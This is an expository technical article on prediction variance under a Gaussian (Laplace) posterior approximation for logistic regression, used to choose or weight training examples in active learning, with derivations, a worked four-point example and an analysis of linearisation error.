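# Prediction variance under a Gaussian posterior approximation as a score for choosing training examples

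## Choosing training examples and the logistic regression classifier

Prediction variance is a score for ranking the examples a classifier could learn from. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, and most classifiers also give a probability for their answer. The probability depends on parameters, which are numbers estimated from a limited set of training examples, and other parameter values would often have fitted those examples almost as well. An example has high prediction variance if its probability changes a lot across the plausible parameter values. With a Gaussian approximation to the uncertainty in the parameters and a linear approximation to the probability, the variance has a closed-form formula, so ranking a large collection requires no retraining. The ranking can help decide which examples to pay someone to label and which labelled examples to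 give extra weight in training.

### Buying labels and weighting labels

In active learning, the learner chooses which unlabelled examples to label next. Labels cost money because someone has to supply them. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where only an expert can interpret a scan or a blood test. Annotation cost is still a problem with large language models, and it is the motivation for *LAUD* (2025), a framework for fine-tuning these models on selected examples.

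The learner usually starts with a small labelled set and chooses further examples to label from a much larger unlabelled set, the pool. *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (2025) gives the aim as the best model with the fewest labels. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) describes the procedure as a loop. The learner trains on the labelled set, scores every example in the pool, and asks an oracle, usually a human annotator, to label the example with the highest score. That example moves to the labelled set, the learner retrains, and the loop repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Methods differ only in the score they use.

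Collecting labels one at a time is slow, so many systems collect them in batches. The set-up in *Cleaning the Pool* (2025) is typical. It begins with b examples drawn at random and then runs A rounds of b examples each, for a total of b + A·b labels. With batches of 100 and 20 rounds, that comes to 2,100. The first batch is random because a model that hasn't been trained on any labels gives poor scores. *LAUD* avoids this cold-start problem by using an off-the-shelf language model for the first round. The classifier in *Cleaning the Pool* is also an example of how simple models are still used. A large pretrained network, which stays fixed, turns each input into a list of numbers, and only a small classification head on top of it learns from the labels. If the head is a single linear layer and there are two classes, training it amounts to logistic regression.

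The reason to choose among training examples is less obvious when they all have labels already. In *Active Bias*, Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum (2017) describe two conflicting practices. Some practitioners favour easy examples, on which the model's error is already low. This protects the model from wrong labels and outliers but slows training, because the model has little left to learn from them. Others favour hard examples, which speeds up training on clean data but does damage on noisy data, where many of the hardest examples are hard because their labels are wrong. Because people often do not know how noisy their data are, Chang and colleagues propose favouring uncertain examples, which the model gets right at some points in training and wrong at others.

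Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each small batch of examples. There are two ways to make this training favor high-scoring examples. One is to draw them into the batches more often. The other is to keep passing through the whole dataset but multiply each example's error by a weight that grows with its score. Chang and colleagues scale the weights to average one, which keeps the overall size of the training steps the same.

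An active learner has to compute its score without knowing the label, whereas Chang and colleagues use the probability of the correct class in the labelled setting. With two classes, this difference does not affect the variance, because the two class probabilities sum to one and therefore have the same variance.

### Logistic regression

Binary logistic regression is the simplest classifier for which the score can be written down, and most of the theory concerns it. It describes each example by a list of numbers called features, x₁ to x_d, and gives every feature a weight. It then adds up the weighted features, together with a constant w₀:

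a = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

The sum a is the logit. (MacKay, whose papers of 1992 come up below, calls it the activation.) It can be any number, positive or negative, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

Adding a constant feature equal to 1 makes the constant w₀ a weight like the others, so the logit is the product w'x of a weight vector w and a feature vector x.

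A spam filter might use two features, the number of links in an email and whether the sender is in the address book (1 if so, 0 if not). If the constant is −2, the weight for links 0.5 and the weight for a known sender −1.5, an email with six links from a stranger has a logit of −2 + 0.5 × 6 = 1 and a spam probability of 0.73. If the same email comes from a known sender, the logit falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. An email with four links from a stranger has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5.

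That last email lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two classes are equally probable. Because the logit is a weighted sum of the features, the boundary is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. The logit grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, but the probability does not, because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Moving the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, while moving it from 4 to 5 raises it by about 0.01.

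### Prior, posterior and MAP estimate

Training has to find the weights. The likelihood of a weight vector is the probability that the model with those weights gives to the training labels. If a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, maximising the likelihood alone makes the weights grow without limit, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always raises the likelihood. Small labelled sets, like those in the first rounds of active learning, are often separable in this way.

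A Bayesian treatment adds a prior, a probability distribution over the weights from before any data came in. The common choice is a Gaussian centred at zero with some variance s₀, which makes very large weights improbable. Prior times likelihood, rescaled so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior: the distribution over the weights once the labels are in. The weight vector with the highest posterior probability is the MAP estimate, short for maximum a posteriori. Finding it means minimising

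−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + ‖w‖² / (2s₀)

where the sum runs over the labelled examples. The first part is the ordinary training loss of logistic regression and the second is the penalty on large weights that practitioners call L2 regularisation or weight decay. So people who train a regularised logistic regression are computing a MAP estimate, whether or not they think of it in those terms. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, set their penalty strength to 1, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1 for every weight. With the penalty in place the function has a single minimum. (Chang and colleagues print the penalty with a minus sign. This must be a slip, since the curvature they go on to compute from it has the sign of a plus.)

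The MAP estimate is one point in the posterior distribution, whose width depends on the data. Suppose the spam filter has seen only a few dozen emails, so that weights of 0.3 and 0.7 for links fit them nearly as well as 0.5. With the other two parameters fixed, link weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give spam probabilities of 0.31, 0.50 and 0.69 for the email with four links from a stranger, and 0.15, 0.18 and 0.21 for an email with one link from a stranger. Uncertainty about the link weight therefore affects the first prediction much more than the second. Prediction variance measures how much a prediction varies across the posterior when all the weights vary together. To make the calculation tractable, the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred at the MAP estimate.

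### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the parameters

A probability of 0.5 can arise for very different reasons. If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5, and, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, watching more tosses will never change that figure. If a coin has never been tossed and may be bent in either direction, someone who considers every bias equally likely will also put the chance of heads at 0.5. But this figure is an average over all possible biases, and a few tosses could change it a lot.

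Suppose one coin has never been tossed and another has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. The best guess for the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both, but the variance of the bias, meaning the coin's unknown true probability of heads, is much larger for the untossed coin. If all biases are equally likely before any tosses, the standard deviation of the bias is 0.29 for the untossed coin and 0.016 for the other.

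Researchers call the fair coin's kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the untossed coin's kind epistemic. In a classifier, aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the parameters were known exactly, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the parameters. Prediction variance is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) similarly describes epistemic uncertainty as variability in the predictions across plausible parameter values.

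Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, name active learning as a case where the kind of uncertainty matters, because the learner can do something to reduce it. They grant that it may not matter to someone who only has to make a prediction. If a hundred near-identical emails split evenly between spam and legitimate mail, one more label would teach the filter almost nothing, because either label is equally likely. Nguyen and colleagues therefore conjecture that epistemic uncertainty is the better guide to which examples to label. *JUCAL* (2026) suggests collecting more labelled examples when epistemic uncertainty dominates, and measuring more features of each example when aleatoric uncertainty does.

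That advice works only because the line between the two kinds of uncertainty can move. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the classifier uses one feature but separate cleanly when it uses a second as well, so the apparent randomness came from a missing measurement. Similarly, someone who knew the full physical state of the coin toss could predict its outcome better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a given model. This matters little for prediction variance, since the score always refers to a given model with a given set of features.

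More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks describe it as the part that more data will remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this description can fail completely. In its construction, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, and the labels in another region all equal a hidden bit. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the bit, but a single label from the second reveals it. Similarly, in logistic regression, if a feature is zero in every labelled example, the likelihood does not depend on that feature's weight. Under the Gaussian prior above, the weight then stays as uncertain as it was at the start, however many such examples are added. An active learner can reduce this uncertainty by requesting labels for examples with the feature, provided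 that the pool contains some, but a learner that only reweights its existing data cannot.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty in terms of densities, information and variances, which are different quantities. They argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything people want from them. The criticism seems fair, and it is a reason to specify what any score computes. Prediction variance measures how much uncertainty about the weights affects a given prediction, assuming that some weight vector is right. It does not include uncertainty about whether a flat decision boundary suits the data, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call model uncertainty and also count as epistemic. If a logistic regression is fitted to classes with a curved boundary, its prediction variance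 will shrink as labels accumulate, but it will keep making errors in the same places.

### Where the score comes from

Choosing data by the variance it would remove comes from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), MacKay proposed three Bayesian criteria for choosing data and noted that their main weakness may be the assumption that the model class is correct. He derived such a criterion for classifiers in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (1992). Cohn's *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design* (1994) built on MacKay's work and Fedorov's 1972 design theory. Schein and Ungar then adapted a design criterion called A-optimality to logistic regression in *A-Optimality for Active Learning of Logistic Regression Classifiers*.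 This criterion picks the example whose label most reduces the summed prediction variance over the pool. By 2007 they had compared it with commonly used heuristics that need less computation. In 2017, Chang and colleagues applied prediction variance to data that already had labels.

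## The Gaussian approximation to the parameter posterior

The posterior over the weights of a logistic regression has no closed form. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2025) contrasts this with linear regression under Gaussian noise, where the log prior and log likelihood are both quadratic in the weights, so their sum is quadratic and the posterior is exactly Gaussian. In logistic regression, the log likelihood contains logarithms of the sigmoid, which are not quadratic. The Laplace approximation replaces the log posterior with the quadratic that matches its height, slope and curvature at the peak. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) traces the method to the 18th century and credits MacKay with bringing it to neural networks.

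### Deriving the Gaussian

Let L(w) be the regularised training loss given earlier. L is the negative log posterior up to a constant, so the posterior is proportional to e^(−L(w)). The normalising constant is an integral over all weight vectors and is usually intractable, but the derivation does not use it.

The first step is to expand L to second order around the MAP estimate ŵ:

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ∇L(ŵ)'(w − ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)'A(w − ŵ)

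Here ∇L(ŵ) is the vector of first derivatives at ŵ and A is the matrix of second derivatives there, known as the Hessian. Since ŵ minimises L, the first derivatives are all zero at that point and the middle term vanishes. Exponentiating what remains gives

posterior ≈ constant × exp(−½ (w − ŵ)'A(w − ŵ))

This is a Gaussian density with mean ŵ and inverse covariance A, so the posterior covariance is S = A⁻¹. With a single parameter, S is one divided by the second derivative, so a more sharply curved minimum gives a smaller variance.

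Daxberger and colleagues point out that the only extra work after ordinary training is computing and inverting the matrix of second derivatives, which is possible even for a model that someone else trained.

### Which examples add curvature

For an example with label 1, the loss is −log p, which in terms of the logit a is log(1 + e^(−a)). Its first derivative in a is p − 1 and its second derivative is p(1 − p). With label 0 the loss is log(1 + e^a) and the first derivative is p, but the second derivative is again p(1 − p). Because a = w'x, each differentiation with respect to the weights brings out a factor of x. The penalty adds 1/s₀ to every diagonal entry. The sum is

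S⁻¹ = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢ' + (1/s₀) I

where the sum runs over the labelled examples, each pᵢ is the probability at the MAP estimate, xx' is the matrix of all products of two features, and I is the identity matrix. Chang and colleagues start from the same matrix when they derive prediction variance for logistic regression. The inverse of a covariance matrix is called the precision, and here it is simply the prior's precision plus a contribution from each example.

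An example's contribution to the posterior precision depends on the curvature of the loss at its logit. The loss curve is nearly flat for examples that the model gets confidently right and nearly a straight line with slope −1 (for label 1) for those it gets confidently wrong, so only the bend between the two has much curvature. The curvature, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at a logit of 0, 0.105 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.002 at 6, so a hundred examples with a logit of 6 contribute about as much as one example on the decision boundary with the same features. A mislabelled example far from the boundary barely narrows the posterior, even though it pulls on the MAP estimate about as hard as any example can.

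Ting gives a geometric reason. A small shift of the boundary changes the classification of nearby points but not of distant ones, so the labels of nearby points determine where the boundary is. Many labels far from the boundary can still leave its position very uncertain.

The label does not appear in the formula. It affects S only by changing the MAP estimate, which changes the probabilities. A learner can therefore estimate how much precision an unlabelled example would add once labelled.

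### A four-point example

Take a classifier with an intercept w₀ and one feature weight w₁, trained on four examples. Those at x = −2 and x = −1 have label 0, and those at x = 1 and x = 2 have label 1. Both parameters have a standard normal prior, so s₀ = 1.

The data are symmetric around zero, which makes the MAP intercept exactly 0. At the MAP estimate the pull of the prior balances the pull of the data, and for the feature weight this condition reads

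w₁ = 2(1 − σ(w₁)) + 4(1 − σ(2w₁))

where σ is the sigmoid. The solution is about 1.01. The fitted probabilities of class 1 are then 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88 from left to right. The table adds up the precision of each parameter.

| Contribution | p(1 − p) | Added to the intercept's precision | Added to the feature weight's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | 1 | 1 |
| x = −1 and x = 1, each | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
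| x = −2 and x = 2, each | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.416 |
| Total | | 1.600 | 2.224 |

The off-diagonal entries of S⁻¹ are sums of p(1 − p)x, whose terms cancel by symmetry, so S is diagonal. Its entries are 1/1.600 = 0.625 for the intercept and 1/2.224 = 0.450 for the feature weight, which give standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.67. Both were 1 before any labels, so the four labels have reduced the uncertainty only modestly.

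The predictions for the outer points are closer to certain than those for the inner ones, so the outer points add only about half as much to the precision of the intercept. But they add twice as much to the precision of the feature weight, because that entry multiplies p(1 − p) by x². The rule that points near the boundary are the most informative therefore holds for the boundary's location but not for the steepness of the sigmoid, which points some way out determine better. With the parameters held at their current values, a fifth example at x = 0 would add 0.25 to the intercept's precision and nothing to the feature weight's. An example about 2.4 from the boundary would add the most to the feature weight's precision, 0.43. Much further out, the exponential decay of p(1 − p) outweighs the growth of x², and an example at x = 10 would add only 0.004.

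### Belief about the weights and spread over repeated datasets

Statisticians who use no prior arrive at almost the same matrix, the Fisher information. It is the expected second derivative of the negative log likelihood over labels drawn at the true parameter values. In logistic regression the second derivative does not depend on the labels, so taking the expectation leaves it unchanged, and the Fisher information is Σ p(1 − p)xx' with the true probabilities in place of the fitted ones. In large samples the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately Gaussian around the true parameters, with the inverse Fisher information as its covariance.

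The two covariance matrices look alike but measure different kinds of spread. S measures the spread of parameter values that remain plausible given one fixed dataset. The inverse Fisher information measures how much estimates would vary across repeated datasets generated from the same true parameters. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, sets out the classical result that links them. For a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters and a large sample, the posterior, centered on its mean, has nearly the same distribution as the error in the maximum likelihood estimate. A region that holds 95% of the posterior then also covers the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets. Freedman warns that the agreement can fail when the model has many parameters relative to the sample size.

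With only four training examples, the running example has a much smaller variance across repeated datasets than under the posterior. Suppose we keep the four values of x, repeatedly draw new labels using the fitted probabilities, and refit the model with the same prior each time. The refitted feature weights average about 0.66 and have a variance of about 0.14, while the posterior variance is 0.450. The prior pulls every estimate towards zero, so the estimates vary little between datasets but are too small on average. Frequentists call this shortfall bias, and the variance does not include it.

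The choice between the readings also affects where to centre the Gaussian. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, distinguish a Gaussian centred at the MAP estimate from one centred at the maximum likelihood estimate. The second ignores the prior in both its mean and its covariance, and they expect the first to be more accurate for many common models. Only the first exists in the running example, because the likelihood has no maximum when any boundary between −1 and 1 separates the classes. The earlier definition of prediction variance implies that S describes belief given one dataset.

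### How accurate the Gaussian is

Chang and colleagues justify the Gaussian on the ground that the posterior of logistic regression is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downward everywhere. Log-concavity rules out a second peak that an approximation built around the first would miss, but the posterior can still be asymmetric, which a Gaussian cannot capture.

The running example is small enough to check by numerical integration. The exact posterior mean of the feature weight is 1.18, while the Gaussian is centred at the peak, 1.01. The exact variances are about 0.66 for the intercept and 0.49 for the feature weight, so the Laplace values of 0.625 and 0.450 are 5% and 8% too small. The relative errors are larger in the tails. The Gaussian gives a 6.7% probability that the feature weight is negative, compared with an exact figure of about 3.5%, and a 2.3% probability that it exceeds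 2.35, compared with 5.6%. The exact posterior is skewed to the right because large positive weights fit separable data well and only the prior makes them less probable, whereas negative weights misclassify all four points unless the intercept corrects some of them.

A weaker prior makes this much worse. With a prior variance of 100 instead of 1, the MAP estimate of the feature weight rises to 3.94 and its Laplace variance to about 20. The Gaussian now gives negative weights a probability of 19%. Under the exact posterior, which is still log-concave, that probability is below 0.1% and the mean weight is above 11. Ting likewise treats well-separated classes as an exception to the usual convergence to a Gaussian, because more data do not narrow the posterior along a direction that separates the classes. When classes overlap, the posterior normally converges. In Ting's one-weight illustration,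 it is visibly skewed with 5 data points and almost Gaussian with 200.

Real data can be awkward too. *Expectation-Propagation for Bayesian Empirical Likelihood Inference* — or rather its 2025 experiment

 on the flights before the Challenger disaster — is a case in point. The data record the launch temperature of 23 space-shuttle missions and whether any component was damaged, and a logistic regression predicts damage from temperature. The posterior is skewed and the Laplace approximation performs poorly. The evidence is indirect, because this posterior comes from an empirical likelihood, which replaces the usual label probabilities with a weaker condition on the prediction errors.

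MacKay remarked that the quadratic approximation converges more slowly for classification than for regression. This is partly because the log posterior in linear regression with Gaussian noise is quadratic from the first data point, whereas in logistic regression it becomes approximately quadratic only as many non-quadratic terms add up. Another reason is that a yes-or-no label carries little information. Each example adds at most 0.25 to the intercept's precision, and those the model predicts confidently add almost nothing, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of labels. In the running example, four labels add 0.60 to the intercept's precision, less than the prior does.

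The amount of data needed depends on the number of parameters. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, measures the error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With d parameters and n examples, this error is of order d/√n, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. Katsevich also proves a lower bound of the same order for one logistic regression model, so in general n must be much larger than d². A linear head on 500 features would therefore need far more than 250,000 labels, whereas the typical labelling budget described earlier was 2,100. A strong prior improves the bounds, and classifiers with few labels and many features usually need strong regularisation anyway.

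Prediction variance depends on the covariance, and Kasprzak and colleagues point out that two distributions can be close in total variation and still have different means or covariances. They derive bounds for means and covariances that users can compute from their data, and work them out for logistic regression, among other models. Katsevich finds that the covariance error is of order d²/n, which is 0.01 when d/√n is 0.1. The skew shifts the mean but, to leading order, does not change the covariance.

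Several authors correct for the skew directly. *Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density* (2026) multiplies the Gaussian by a function that tilts it to one side. Katsevich gives a formula that estimates the gap between the posterior's mean and its peak from the third derivatives of the log posterior. In the running example, the formula gives 0.22, and the actual gap is 0.18.

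Some of these errors do not matter if the score is used only to rank examples. If S is too small by the same factor in every direction, every variance computed from it shrinks by that factor and the ranking does not change. The errors are nearly even in the running example, where the Laplace variances are 5% and 8% too small with the standard prior and both roughly half their exact values with the wide prior. They are not guaranteed to be this even when there are many features and the labelled data separate the classes along only some of them.

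## From uncertain parameters to the variance of a prediction

The Gaussian describes the weights, but the score depends on the variance of a probability computed from them. If w has covariance S, the linear function g'w has variance g'Sg for any fixed vector g. The sigmoid makes the probability nonlinear in the weights, so Chang and colleagues replace the probability with its linear approximation at the MAP estimate.

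### Deriving the score

Let p(w) be the probability of class 1 for some example as a function of the weights, p its value at the MAP estimate ŵ, and g the vector of its derivatives there. The first-order Taylor expansion is

p(w) ≈ p + g'(w − ŵ)

The first term is a constant and contributes no variance. Under the Gaussian, w − ŵ has mean zero and covariance S, so

Var p(w) ≈ E[(g'(w − ŵ))²] = g' E[(w − ŵ)(w − ŵ)'] g = g'Sg

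This holds for any classifier whose probabilities are differentiable in its parameters. In logistic regression, the weights affect the probability only through the logit a = w'x. The sigmoid has derivative p(1 − p) and the logit has gradient x, so the chain rule gives g = p(1 − p)x. Substituting,

g'Sg = p²(1 − p)² x'Sx = p²(1 − p)² v

where v = x'Sx is the logit variance. In the four-point example, an input at x = 0 has a probability of 0.5 and a logit variance equal to the variance of the intercept, 0.625. Its prediction variance is 0.0625 × 0.625 = 0.039, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.20.

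Statisticians call this calculation the delta method. Xu and Long (2005) describe it as a general way to compute confidence intervals for functions of estimated parameters, including the predicted probabilities of a logit model. In *A-Optimality for Active Learning of Logistic Regression Classifiers*, Schein and Ungar had derived the same expression using a frequentist approach. They expand around the true weights and treat the estimate as random, with the inverse of the regularised Fisher information as its covariance. They don't believe that a logistic regression generated the labels, so they define the true weights as the limit of the estimates as the training set grows.

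They also call the single-example variance c-optimality, a term from experimental design. A designer who follows c-optimality picks the measurements that most reduce the variance at one chosen input. Ranking a pool by prediction variance instead picks the inputs where the variance is already high, and labelling those inputs may not be the best way to reduce variance elsewhere.

### The two factors

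The logit variance v measures how uncertain the weighted sum is for a particular combination of features. It depends on the covariances between weights as well as their individual variances, because errors in different weights can cancel. Suppose a spam filter has one feature for the word "free" and another for "winner", each equal to 1 if the word appears, and the two words have always appeared together in training. The labels then constrain the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight, no constant term, and 48 such emails near the decision boundary, the posterior variance of each weight is 0.52 and their covariance is −0.48. An email with both words has a logit variance of 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. An email with only one of the words has a logit variance of 0.52, more than six times as much, even though its sum includes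 fewer uncertain weights.

The other factor, p²(1 − p)², is the squared slope of the sigmoid. It converts the variance of the logit into the variance of the probability, and the slope is squared because variance is in squared units. The factor is 0.0625 at a probability of 0.5, 0.0081 at 0.9 and 0.0001 at 0.99. An example therefore has high prediction variance only if its logit is uncertain and its probability responds to changes in the logit. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2019) describes the same product for neural networks as a combination of parameter sensitivity and parameter uncertainty.

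### More than two classes

With C classes, the usual model has a weight vector and a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π_c = e^(a_c) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_C))

Each probability now has its own gradient g_c in the full list of weights, and S is the covariance matrix of that full list. In their 2007 evaluation of active learning for logistic regression, Schein and Ungar add up the variances of the class probabilities, which gives the score

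Σ_c g_c'S g_c

The derivative of π_c with respect to its own logit is π_c(1 − π_c), and with respect to the logit of another class k it is −π_cπ_k. Multiplying by x gives the derivatives with respect to the corresponding weights. The negative sign appears because the probabilities sum to one, so raising one class's logit lowers the other classes' probabilities.

With two classes, the sum is twice the binary score, so the ranking does not change. With more classes, the score depends on how many classes share the probability. If the logits have independent errors with variance 1, a prediction split evenly between two classes, with the rest ruled out, scores 0.25. An even split among three classes scores 0.22, and an even split among ten scores 0.09.

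Nilsen and colleagues compute the whole covariance matrix of the class probabilities, but the summed score uses only its diagonal. The off-diagonal entries show which probabilities move in opposite directions. They would help someone find out whether the model is uncertain between two particular classes, though they aren't necessary for a single ranking score.

### Linearising the logit instead

The derivation above linearises the probability. In his 1992 paper on classification networks, MacKay linearised only the logit, which gives the logit a Gaussian distribution with variance v, and then passed that whole distribution through the sigmoid. Linearising the logit is an approximation in a neural network but is exact in logistic regression, where the logit is already linear in the weights.

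Statisticians face the same choice when they put a confidence interval around a predicted probability. In *Prediction confidence intervals after logistic regression*, Inlow advises users of the statistical package Stata to compute the interval for the logit first and then transform its ends into probabilities. An input at x = 4 in the four-point example shows why. It has a logit of 4.03, a probability of 0.98 and a logit variance of 7.8. The delta method gives a 95% interval for the probability from 0.89 to 1.08, whose upper end is impossible. On the logit scale the interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5, which transforms to probabilities between 0.19 and 0.9999. Only this second interval extends below 0.5, where the other class would be more likely than the one the classifier predicts.

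Chang and colleagues point out that their linearisation makes the distribution of the probability itself Gaussian. This is tolerable at x = 0, where only about 1% of the Gaussian lies outside the range from 0 to 1, but at x = 4 more than a third of it lies above 1.

MacKay's purpose was to improve the predicted probability, and he called the result the moderated output. It is the average of the sigmoid over the Gaussian logit, an integral with no closed form. The usual way around this replaces the sigmoid with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which has a similar S shape. Matching the slopes of the two curves at zero gives σ(a) ≈ Φ(λa) with λ² = π/8. The average of Φ over a Gaussian does have a closed form: if a has mean m and variance v, the average of Φ(λa) is Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²v)). Going back from Φ to the sigmoid gives

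moderated output = σ(a / √(1 + πv/8))

with a now the logit at the MAP estimate. The correction shrinks the logit towards zero, and shrinks it more when the logit is uncertain. At x = 4 it divides the logit by about 2, so the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Numerical integration over the Gaussian logit gives 0.89.

Constants other than π/8 ≈ 0.393 are possible. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (Daunizeau, 2017) obtains 3/π² ≈ 0.304 by matching the variance of the logistic distribution to that of a Gaussian. Fitting the constant to simulations with means from −10 to 10 and variances from 1/16 to 256 instead gives 0.368, with relative errors below 2%. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) finds that the best constant depends on the range of means and variances, and that π/8 sometimes fits better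 than 0.368. These differences are small compared with the effect of omitting the correction.

MacKay compared the moderated and unmoderated outputs of trained networks on an artificial classification problem. He measured error on test examples as the negative log of the probability given to the correct label, and the moderated outputs generally had lower error. Both outputs have the same accuracy on a two-class problem, because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign, so the same class is always more probable under both.

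Moderation helps under the log measure, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For the input at x = 4, averaging over the exact posterior instead of the Gaussian gives a probability of 0.92, roughly halfway between the unmoderated 0.98 and the moderated 0.88. But if labels occur with that probability, the expected log error is 0.33 for the unmoderated output and 0.28 for the moderated one. The unmoderated output has a slightly smaller error when it is right, but a much larger one in the 8% of cases when it is wrong.

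The correction is still used with more than two classes. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) lists a version that divides each class's logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of that logit, before applying the softmax. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to a model that keeps updating while in use, because a single parameter estimate discards the posterior uncertainty and sampling takes more computation. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) samples the logits instead, because an earlier comparison by Yang and colleagues found sampling with the full covariance more accurate and better calibrated than the corrected softmax.

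A moderated output still cannot replace prediction variance as a score, because at a mean logit of 0 it equals 0.5 whatever the logit variance. It therefore cannot distinguish the untossed coin from the one known to be fair. Distinguishing them requires the variance of the sigmoid, which can be computed from the same Gaussian over the logit.

### How large the linearisation error is

The table compares the first-order formula with numerical integration over the Gaussian logit.

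| Logit at the MAP estimate | Logit variance v | First-order formula | Integration over the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.011 |
| 0 (x = 0 in the four-point example) | 0.625 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.130 |
| 4.03 (x = 4 in the four-point example) | 7.8 | 0.0023 | 0.043 |

The value in the third row is impossible. A quantity between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so if its mean is m, its variance cannot exceed m − m² = m(1 − m), which is at most 0.25. The variance equals 0.25 only when the quantity is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. On the decision boundary, the first-order formula gives a variance above 0.25 whenever v is greater than 4.

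The formula overshoots there because the straight line keeps rising at the sigmoid's steepest slope while the sigmoid flattens out. For small v, the relative excess at the boundary is about v/2, or 5% at v = 0.1 and 10% at v = 0.2. At v = 0.625 it is 29%.

Far from the boundary, the linear approximation underestimates the variance instead, and the error can be much larger. At x = 4, the sigmoid is almost flat at the MAP estimate, so the linear approximation is almost flat too. But the logit has a standard deviation of 2.8, and about 7.5% of its Gaussian distribution lies below zero, where the other class is more probable. Because the linear approximation uses only the slope at the MAP estimate, it does not account for the steep part of the curve and gives a variance about 18 times too small.

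Daunizeau warns of this behaviour in general terms, noting that the Taylor series of a sigmoid converges very slowly and is therefore a poor way to approximate the moments of a Gaussian variable passed through a sigmoid. His comparisons concern the mean, for which a second-order expansion can give a value above one. Adding another term to the expansion therefore does not reliably fix the problem.

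### When the error changes the ranking

A uniform error in the formula, like a uniform error in S, would leave the ranking unchanged. The formula always ranks two examples with the same logit correctly. At a fixed logit it is proportional to v, and Daunizeau notes that the variance of the sigmoid also rises steadily with v, towards a limit of 0.25, so the formula and the variance both rank the example with the larger v first.

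The first-order formula can rank candidates in the wrong order when their logits differ and at least one of the logit variances is large. The first and last rows of the table could easily be two candidates in one pool if the model had more features. The formula scores the boundary example, with v = 0.2, five times as high as the distant one, whereas integration scores the distant example almost four times as high as the boundary one. A learner that uses the formula would therefore pass over inputs that the model classifies confidently only because it has seen too little data.

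This is most likely early in active learning, when there are few labels and v varies widely over the pool. Weak priors and unfamiliar inputs also make it more likely. With many labels and moderate features, nearly every v is small and the formula is accurate enough to rank by, at least for inputs that resemble the training data.

### Integrating over the logit

For a two-class model, removing the linearisation error takes little computation. The posterior may cover thousands of weights, but the probability of one example depends on them only through the logit, so only a one-dimensional integral is needed. The formula already requires the logit's mean and variance. For the last three rows of the table, a sum over about 25 evenly spaced values of the logit gives the printed digits.

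Daunizeau gives an identity that simplifies the work:

Var(p) = m(1 − m) − E[p(1 − p)]

where m is the average of p over the Gaussian logit. It follows from writing p² as p − p(1 − p). The first term is the total variance of a yes-or-no label with probability m, and the second is its aleatoric part. At x = 0 in the four-point example, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.030 from uncertainty about the weights and 0.220 from the randomness of the label. So the epistemic share is only 12%, even after just four labels.

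Fauvel and Chalk (2021), in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*, use the same split to search for settings that make an experiment succeed when each trial reveals only success or failure. Earlier work had estimated the epistemic part by sampling. Fauvel and Chalk found an exact expression for models that use Φ in place of the sigmoid. With s the mean of the latent score (their counterpart of the logit) and v its variance, it is

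Var Φ = m(1 − m) − 2T(s / √(1 + v), 1 / √(1 + 2v))

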